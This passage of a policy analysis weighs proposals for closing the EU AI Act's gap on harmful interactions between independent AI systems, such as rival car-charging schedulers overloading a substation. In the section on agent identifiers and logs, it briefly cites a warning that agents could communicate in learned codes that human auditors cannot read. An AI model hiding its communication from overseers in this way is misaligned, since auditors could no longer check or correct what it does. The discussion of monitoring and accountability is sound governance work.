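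Calls to "fix the design" of the Act can mean different things. DIGITALEUROPE and Raposo want a lighter law. Nugteren and Gardhouse and colleagues find that no one has to examine what happens between independent systems, and fixing that would probably add a duty or a power. Support for one change doesn't imply support for the other, though a legislator could do both by cutting paperwork for single systems and making someone responsible for their interactions.

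### What more time can mend

The delay helps with some of the problems in this dispute and makes one of them worse.

| Problem | What would solve it | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Missing standards | Standards bodies finish them and the Commission lists them | Helps, if they appear well before the duties start |
| Missing national authorities | Governments appoint and fund them | Helps, though it also reduces the pressure to act |
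| Unclear duties where a deployer connects several products | Guidelines on Articles 25 and 26 | Helps only if the Commission uses the time to write them |
| Older systems with no duties | A change in the law, or a redesign that ends the exemption | Makes it worse |
| No duty to look for harmful interactions between independent systems | A new duty or power | None |

The Commission has relevant guidance to write before December 2027. The amended Act calls for guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, which could specify who must test a chain of products. By 2 September 2027 the Commission must also publish guidance on how providers should plan their monitoring after sale, which could explain when Article 72 requires a provider to analyse interactions with other AI systems. This guidance will include a voluntary template. The original Act called for a binding template, which could have required every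 provider to describe the systems around its own.

The delay also postpones evidence that could settle part of the argument. Defenders of the Act say Article 9 already requires providers to consider foreseeable interactions, but critics doubt that this requirement covers much. An authority's first decision on a case like that of the two traffic controllers would be more informative than either side's reading of the text, but it is unlikely before 2028.

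Legislators may return to the subject before then. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* describes the Commission's next step, planned for early 2027, as a "digital fitness check" of the combined effect of EU digital laws. Businesses will probably use it to ask for fewer duties, but the Act's critics could also use it to propose new ones.

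## Proposals for closing the gap, from guidance to new law

Some proposals for closing the gap need no change in the law, so the Commission could act on them before December 2027. Most of these rely on the duties on high-risk systems, so they would do little about software such as the car-charging schedulers, which probably doesn't count as high-risk. To put duties on the charging firms, the EU would have to extend the high-risk list or pass new legislation.

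### Guidance and standards on foreseeable interactions

The Act lets the Commission issue guidelines and ask the European standards bodies for technical standards. Nugteren wants the Commission to use both to settle what Article 9 requires of a provider whose system will foreseeably interact with other AI systems. The provider would have to consider how its system behaves under competitive pressure, when it receives conflicting instructions, and when it deals with systems that pursue other goals, but would not have to test it with every possible partner.

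Responsibility would depend on what each company can observe. The provider of a general-purpose model would document how the model tends to behave towards other agents and state where nobody has tested this. System providers and deployers, who know the setting, would do most of the testing. Under such guidance, Schnurr's hospital would be expected to test all four products together. Nugteren also suggests contract templates that would let a hospital specify how a new agent must identify itself, coordinate with existing systems and keep logs. A further guideline would explain when a system that keeps learning from its interactions has changed enough to need a new assessment.

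Officials would need agreed terms for the dangers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls for a classification with four types of risk:

- errors that pass from one agent to the next
- unsafe collective behaviour by agents that are safe individually
- responsibility that becomes obscure because several providers are involved
- small changes that a long-running agent accumulates until it no longer matches the system that passed its assessment

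Companies can already consult *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which arranges risks and controls in three cumulative tiers. It does not claim to cover narrow systems trained by reinforcement learning, and a charging scheduler could well be one.

Guidelines are easy to issue, but they do not bind the courts. Standards have more legal weight, but writing them before anyone knows which tests work could entrench the wrong ones, so Nugteren wants pilot projects first.

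A charging firm that followed such guidance could find the danger without seeing any rival's code. It could run three copies of its own scheduler on a simulated substation with 2.5 MW of spare capacity and see the load rise by 3.6 MW. But the firm would be free to ignore the guidance unless its software were classed as high-risk.

### Joint tests and audits of integrated systems

The Act already provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Nugteren proposes sandboxes where several providers test their products together. The Act defines a sandbox plan as an agreement between the authority and "the participating provider" (as reproduced by Osborne Clarke), so officials would probably have to coordinate several plans. Companies may also be reluctant to show unreleased products to rivals, and the results would go out of date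 as soon as any company changed its software. A joint test would reveal the charging overload only if all three firms volunteered and somebody supplied the substation's limit.

Audits of integrated systems would check the connections in a finished installation. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, compare such audits in AI with those in aerospace, where they date from the 1960s. Aerospace audits use independent auditors, follow a recognised standard, and test the whole system when the fault they are checking for could affect all of it.

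Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found only 58 on AI audits that examined integration. About two thirds of the 58 proposed or described an audit instead of applying an existing method. Nearly three quarters took an internal approach, and fewer than 5% cited an established standard or certification. Legislators who required these audits in 2024 would therefore have had no settled method to prescribe. The search ended in November 2024, so practice may have improved since.

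Aerospace is also an imperfect model. Davis and colleagues attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, largely to integration failures, which occurred even though the industry requires such audits. An aircraft also has a manufacturer that can commission the audit and fix the problems it finds. Where the 58 documents deal with several AI systems, they describe chains, such as a language model that summarises patient records for a program that predicts risk. An audit of such a chain would suit the hospital, but the three charging firms have no common manufacturer or customer to order one.

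An auditor would also need a way to represent the whole arrangement. In *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) draw a decision process as a network of information and the steps that software or people take to transform it. They tried this on a recruitment tool at a large public-sector organisation, mapping the provider's system and the deployer's hiring process together. This helped them see whether the deployer used the tool as its provider intended.

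The method does not allow loops, so it cannot directly represent two traffic controllers that keep reacting to each other. It could represent the charging case, in which three schedulers respond to one price and their decisions add up to one load. But an auditor could draw that diagram only after learning that all three schedulers existed.

### Agent identifiers and shared logs

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents need shared technical systems outside themselves as well as training to behave well, just as road safety needs traffic lights as well as driving lessons. It calls these systems "agent infrastructure". An agent ID would identify one running copy of an agent, with its own user, memory and tools. Identity binding would link that copy to a person or company. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it for legal proceedings.

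Nugteren also proposes logs detailed enough to reconstruct a sequence of interactions, kept longer where the risk is greater. European standards bodies would write common formats for both. These measures mainly serve the duty to explain. If agents from three developers each took one step in an attack on a platform, the platform could work out whom to contact, and the developers could compare their records.

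Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. People can also strip identifying data from content, and those planning an attack have the most reason to do so. Online services could refuse agents without IDs, but this would also shut out some harmless ones. The logs may also become harder to read. Nugteren warns that agents could start communicating in learned codes that human auditors do not understand.

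IDs and logs would shorten the investigation of the charging outage but would not prevent the outage, because the schedulers never communicate. A commitment device, another idea from Chan and colleagues, might prevent it by enforcing promises between agents. If the firms promised that no more than two of them would charge at once, the load would never exceed 9.9 MW. Each firm could charge two thirds of the time, so four hours of charging would take six. The firms would need to know the substation's limit, and because they are competitors, they would also need legal advice before coordinating when they buy electricity.

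### Reports from outsiders and joint investigations

Nugteren wants the AI Office and national governments to accept substantiated reports from researchers, civil society groups and users, who may notice patterns that don't appear in any single provider's logs. It was outside researchers who found the effect of pricing software at German petrol stations. The authorities would need staff to separate sound reports from mistaken ones.

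Nugteren also wants guidance on when companies should investigate incidents together, what they should share at a minimum, and what the AI Office should do when an incident crosses borders. Joint investigations would take a lot of expert time. Nugteren notes that in Zhang and colleagues' study of failed tasks, experts took more than 30 hours to label the logs and remained uncertain about 15–30% of the cases. Guidance also cannot force a company to hand over trade secrets.

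The grid operator could use the new channel to report the charging outage, but the authority receiving the report could not order changes to compliant software outside the high-risk class. Its most useful response would be to pass the report to the energy regulator, so Nugteren proposes formal links between the AI Office, sector regulators and competition authorities.

### Extending the high-risk list

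Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III through a delegated act, a binding measure that does not need a full legislative procedure. Parliament or the Council can block the act within three months, or six if they extend the period. A new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas, and its risk must at least equal that of uses already on the list. The Commission must weigh eleven criteria, including how many people the harm could affect and how autonomously the system acts.

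Nugteren describes a "Risk Jump" proposed by Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo, under which a highly autonomous system would automatically be classified as high-risk, whatever its field. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, argues more cautiously that agents' autonomy, use of tools and coordination may justify updating Annex III. Nugteren wants the Commission to consider an autonomy threshold when it uses Article 7. The threshold would have to account for whether an agent can act long after receiving its instructions and for what its tools can do, since searching the web is much less dangerous than moving money.

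The Commission's power under Article 7 does not extend to a rule that applies "whatever its field", so legislators would have to amend the Act. Such a rule is attractive because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, most agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk. The objection is that agents are becoming ordinary software. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) warn in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, that adding ever more high-risk areas could in the extreme make most AI systems high-risk, which would defeat the purpose of having classes. They would add areas selectively, and first watch how well contracts and market pressure control general-purpose systems.

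A system's autonomy is also a poor predictor of how it will interact with other systems. The charging schedulers do one narrow task in response to one number, so a sensible autonomy threshold would exclude them. A better delegated act would add software that controls large numbers of devices on an electricity network. How widely a system is used is one of the criteria in Article 7, so the Commission could consider the combined effect of many similar products, which the ordinary test for safety components leaves out. The firms' lawyers would reply that timing when a customer's car charges is not part of operating critical infrastructure.

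If the act survived that challenge, each firm would have to consider the well-known danger of simultaneous charging and could spread out the times at which its cars start charging. After a first outage, an authority could use Article 82 to require this even of a firm that had met every requirement. But companies that sell a small saving on an electricity bill would take on the full set of high-risk duties. This is the smallest legal change that would give the charging firms a duty, though each would still be responsible only for its own product.

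### When a review could reopen the Act

Larger changes need a legislative proposal from the Commission. Article 112 sets several dates on which the Commission must consider making one. The last column shows how long the postponed duties will have applied by each date.

| Deadline | Task for the Commission | Experience with the high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | Check whether Annex III and the list of banned practices need changes | None before December 2027 |
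| 2 August 2028 | Report on new Annex III areas, the supervision system and the AI Office's powers | 8 months for Annex III uses, none for products |
| 2 August 2029 | Review the whole Act and, where appropriate, propose amendments | 20 months for Annex III uses, 12 for products |
| 2 August 2031 | Assess enforcement | 44 months for Annex III uses, 36 for products |

The 2028 report is the first natural time to propose a new area for Annex III, but there will be hardly any cases to learn from by then. The 2029 review is a better opportunity to propose a new duty. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force and the Omnibus took eight months, so an amendment proposed in August 2029 might become law at any time between spring 2030 and late 2032. Companies would then need time to prepare. The Commission can also propose amendments earlier if technological developments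 justify them.

Article 112 also requires the AI Office to develop a method for evaluating risk levels, which will guide all the reviews. If that method scores one system at a time, the reviews will probably overlook combinations of systems, however many incidents have happened by then. Persuading the Office to include interactions would need no legislation and could influence every later decision about the high-risk list.

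### Broader systemic-risk duties

Hacker and colleagues want to broaden the definition of systemic risk, which now covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. They would remove that limit and the requirement that a risk significantly affect the EU market. Providers of older or smaller models could then have to assess collective harms such as large-scale discrimination.

Legislators could spare small companies by defining the risk broadly and deciding separately who has duties, for instance based on company size, training computation or release date. This would also solve what Hacker and colleagues call a moving-target problem, in which a model stops counting as systemically risky because a better one appears, even though people still use the old model as before.

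The paper takes the Digital Services Act (DSA) as a partial model. The DSA requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess how their services, including recommendation algorithms, could spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections or public health. They must then reduce those risks, pay for a yearly independent audit and publish reports. In effect, each company must examine what happens when its algorithms interact with millions of users and other companies' content.

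This duty has changed at least one product. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok for not assessing the risks before it launched a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the scheme within days and in August agreed to withdraw it from the EU permanently. It is much harder to show that the yearly assessments make platforms safer, because companies write their own and nobody can observe the same platform without them. Hacker and colleagues also cite critics who say the DSA's list of risks is so open-ended that political pressure and negotiation with the platforms can influence what the risks are taken to mean.

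Hacker and colleagues want a joint assessment under the AI Act and the DSA when a platform contains AI. Under the AI Act, a platform that manages its risks under the DSA is normally presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties for its embedded models. They accept this presumption only if the assessment covers how the platform and the model affect each other. For example, an assessment of the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing should include how it changes what people find when they search.

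The DSA relies on a company that owns the place where the interactions happen and can redesign it. That approach would suit a large platform full of shopping agents but not rival schedulers on a public grid. The charging firms may not provide a general-purpose model, and their outage would be too small to count as systemic.

### Duties shared along the value chain

Meyers and colleagues propose "value-chain neutrality", meaning that the law should be neutral about how companies divide the work of building AI. One company would still have the main responsibility before a product goes on sale. After that, every company in the chain would have to ensure that all of them had the information they needed to meet their obligations and resolve incidents quickly. An authority or a user could expect an answer from any of them.

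This would fill a gap in the Act, which does not currently require the provider of a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk level and the companies that build on it to tell each other about serious incidents. In the hospital, the vendor of the risk estimator would have to tell the vendor of the ward alarm that the estimator's scores had changed.

The paper also proposes a common incident database modelled on aviation safety and on the public catalogue that gives each software flaw a unique number. Companies would report in a standard format and could delay publication until they had fixed the problem. Clear rules would establish that competitors can share this information without breaking competition law. Meyers and colleagues want industry to build the database and the Commission to step in if it does not. Amazon and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported the project,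 and large companies usually prefer general principles to detailed duties.

A shared duty can also recreate the problem of many hands, because each company may assume that another has passed on the warning. Meyers and colleagues partly anticipate this, noting that the Act does not specify what happens to a company that withholds information. They ask for clearer enforcement and a way to settle disputes.

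Rival charging firms do not supply or buy from one another, so they are not part of the same value chain and would have no duties to each other. The database could still help if similar outages occurred in several towns and someone noticed the pattern.

### A duty on whoever connects systems or runs the network

Thompson recommended that organisations name in advance the people who must watch for structural failures. Legislators could apply this idea to connected AI systems in two ways.

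One proposal is to make whoever connects finished AI systems responsible for testing the connection. This would remove the doubt about the hospital, but it would give hospitals and small utilities a job that many lack the staff to do. The rule would also be hard to apply to chains that form automatically. Meyers and colleagues point out that some chains exist only for a single request, when one AI service calls on others to answer it. The law could make the company that runs the first service responsible, but that company may not know which services the others call in turn.

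The other is to make the operator of a shared network look for dangerous combinations and give it the authority to act. In the charging case, the grid operator would have to cap or stagger the charging, which would prevent the outage whether or not the schedulers counted as AI. Germany's rules on throttling home chargers already provide much of this authority. But a network operator with a monopoly might find it cheaper to restrict its customers than to strengthen its cables, so a regulator would have to supervise how it used its authority.

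Share trading is the best-developed precedent for this approach. Under MiFID II, an EU law on financial markets that has applied since January 2018, firms that trade by algorithm must test their programs, set limits on them and be able to cancel all their orders at once. Exchanges must provide a place to test algorithms, require members to mark which algorithm produced each order, and pause or restrict trading when a price moves sharply. High-frequency traders must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time, so that investigators can put different firms' records in order.

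These rules provide the identifiers, comparable logs and joint testing that Nugteren wants for AI agents. The exchange can also stop trading, whatever the cause, so it doesn't have to predict which programs will react badly to each other.

The evidence that pauses work is fairly good but not conclusive. During the Flash Crash, the price steadied after a five-second pause. Researchers at ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, studied pauses on European exchanges in 2016 and found that prices fluctuated less afterwards, though trading became more expensive. Prices might have steadied somewhat without the pauses, since extreme movements tend to subside.

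The rules for firms and exchanges can limit damage, but they do not prevent every sudden fall. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion by mistake. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but $1.4 billion of shares were sold on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the rest, and several share indices dropped briefly. The cause was one firm's mistake rather than a failure of interaction between systems.

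Traders can wait five minutes, but a grid operator that stops the flow of electricity causes the outage it wants to avoid. Grids therefore need caps that take effect before the limit is reached. An exchange also has contracts with its members and can exclude them. A grid operator can similarly impose conditions on the customers who connect to its network, but the open internet has no single operator that could do so for all the agents from different companies that interact there.

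### Assessing cumulative effects

Environmental law deals directly with harm that builds up from small contributions. Before an authority permits a large project, the EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive requires the developer to describe the project's likely effects, including how they add to those of other existing or approved projects. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for using size thresholds that ignored this accumulation. Peat-digging projects could each stay below the threshold and together destroy the bogs, much as each charging firm stays below the substation's limit.

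A similar rule for AI would require the provider of software that controls devices on a shared network to consider the products already on it. In the charging case, the first two firms would pass and the third would fail, although its product was identical to theirs. The rule would prevent the outage, but it would put the whole burden on the newcomer.

Experience with environmental assessments is discouraging. When Lourdes Cooper and William Sheate reviewed 50 British environmental statements from 1989 to 2000, about half never mentioned cumulative effects. A developer has little reason to study its neighbours' projects thoroughly, and often lacks the data. AI providers would face the same problems and more. A planning authority knows which quarries and wind farms it has approved, but nobody keeps a register of the schedulers active behind each substation. A software company can also double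 its local customers or rewrite its program within weeks, whereas a quarry stays in one place.

A second environmental law, the Strategic Environmental Assessment Directive, offers a better model. It puts the duty on the public authority that draws up a plan for a whole area. A grid operator could likewise decide how much automated charging each substation can take and divide the 2.5 MW among all the firms, leaving room for firms that arrive later. Each firm would then need to know only its own share.

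### Joint liability

Joint liability would address the duty to repair. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission proposed this for products that different companies supply as one "commercial and technological unit", such as a smart-home system. If a victim could show that at least one part had caused the damage in a way that gave rise to liability, but not which part, each company would be liable for the whole amount. This goes further than the Product Liability Directive, which requires a claimant to show that a particular company's product was defective, or at least probably so.

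The proposal would help people harmed by a chain whose suppliers cooperate. It would not cover the charging firms, which have no agreement with each other and may have done nothing that makes them liable. To include them, a legislator would have to make companies liable simply because their automated systems had contributed to a harmful combined effect.

Suppose the outage ruined €90,000 worth of frozen food. Under joint liability, the households could collect the full €90,000 from any one firm, which would then have to seek €30,000 from each of the other two. A small firm might go bankrupt paying for damage caused partly by rivals whose plans it could not see. If each firm owed only its own third, small firms would be safer, but the households would lose €30,000 whenever one of the three was insolvent. Either rule would give the firms a reason to stagger their charging or buy insurance.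 But a firm can respond only if it knows how close the substation is to its limit, so liability would work best if the grid operator also had a duty to share that figure.

### Replacing fixed risk classes

Paz would go furthest and stop relying on fixed risk classes. Regulators would map the companies, incentives and feedback loops in a sector, simulate a rule before adopting it, and revise it as people adapted. The duty to look for harmful interactions would fall mainly on the regulator. Companies would face rules that kept changing. Because Paz offers no draft legislation, it is unclear what companies would have to do at a given time or what would break the law.

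Simulation could still improve the more modest reforms if the regulator chose its assumptions well. In Hirth's study, the new local peaks almost disappeared once electricity prices could respond to demand. A regulator that simulated only fixed prices might impose strict charging limits nationwide when only a few neighbourhoods needed them.
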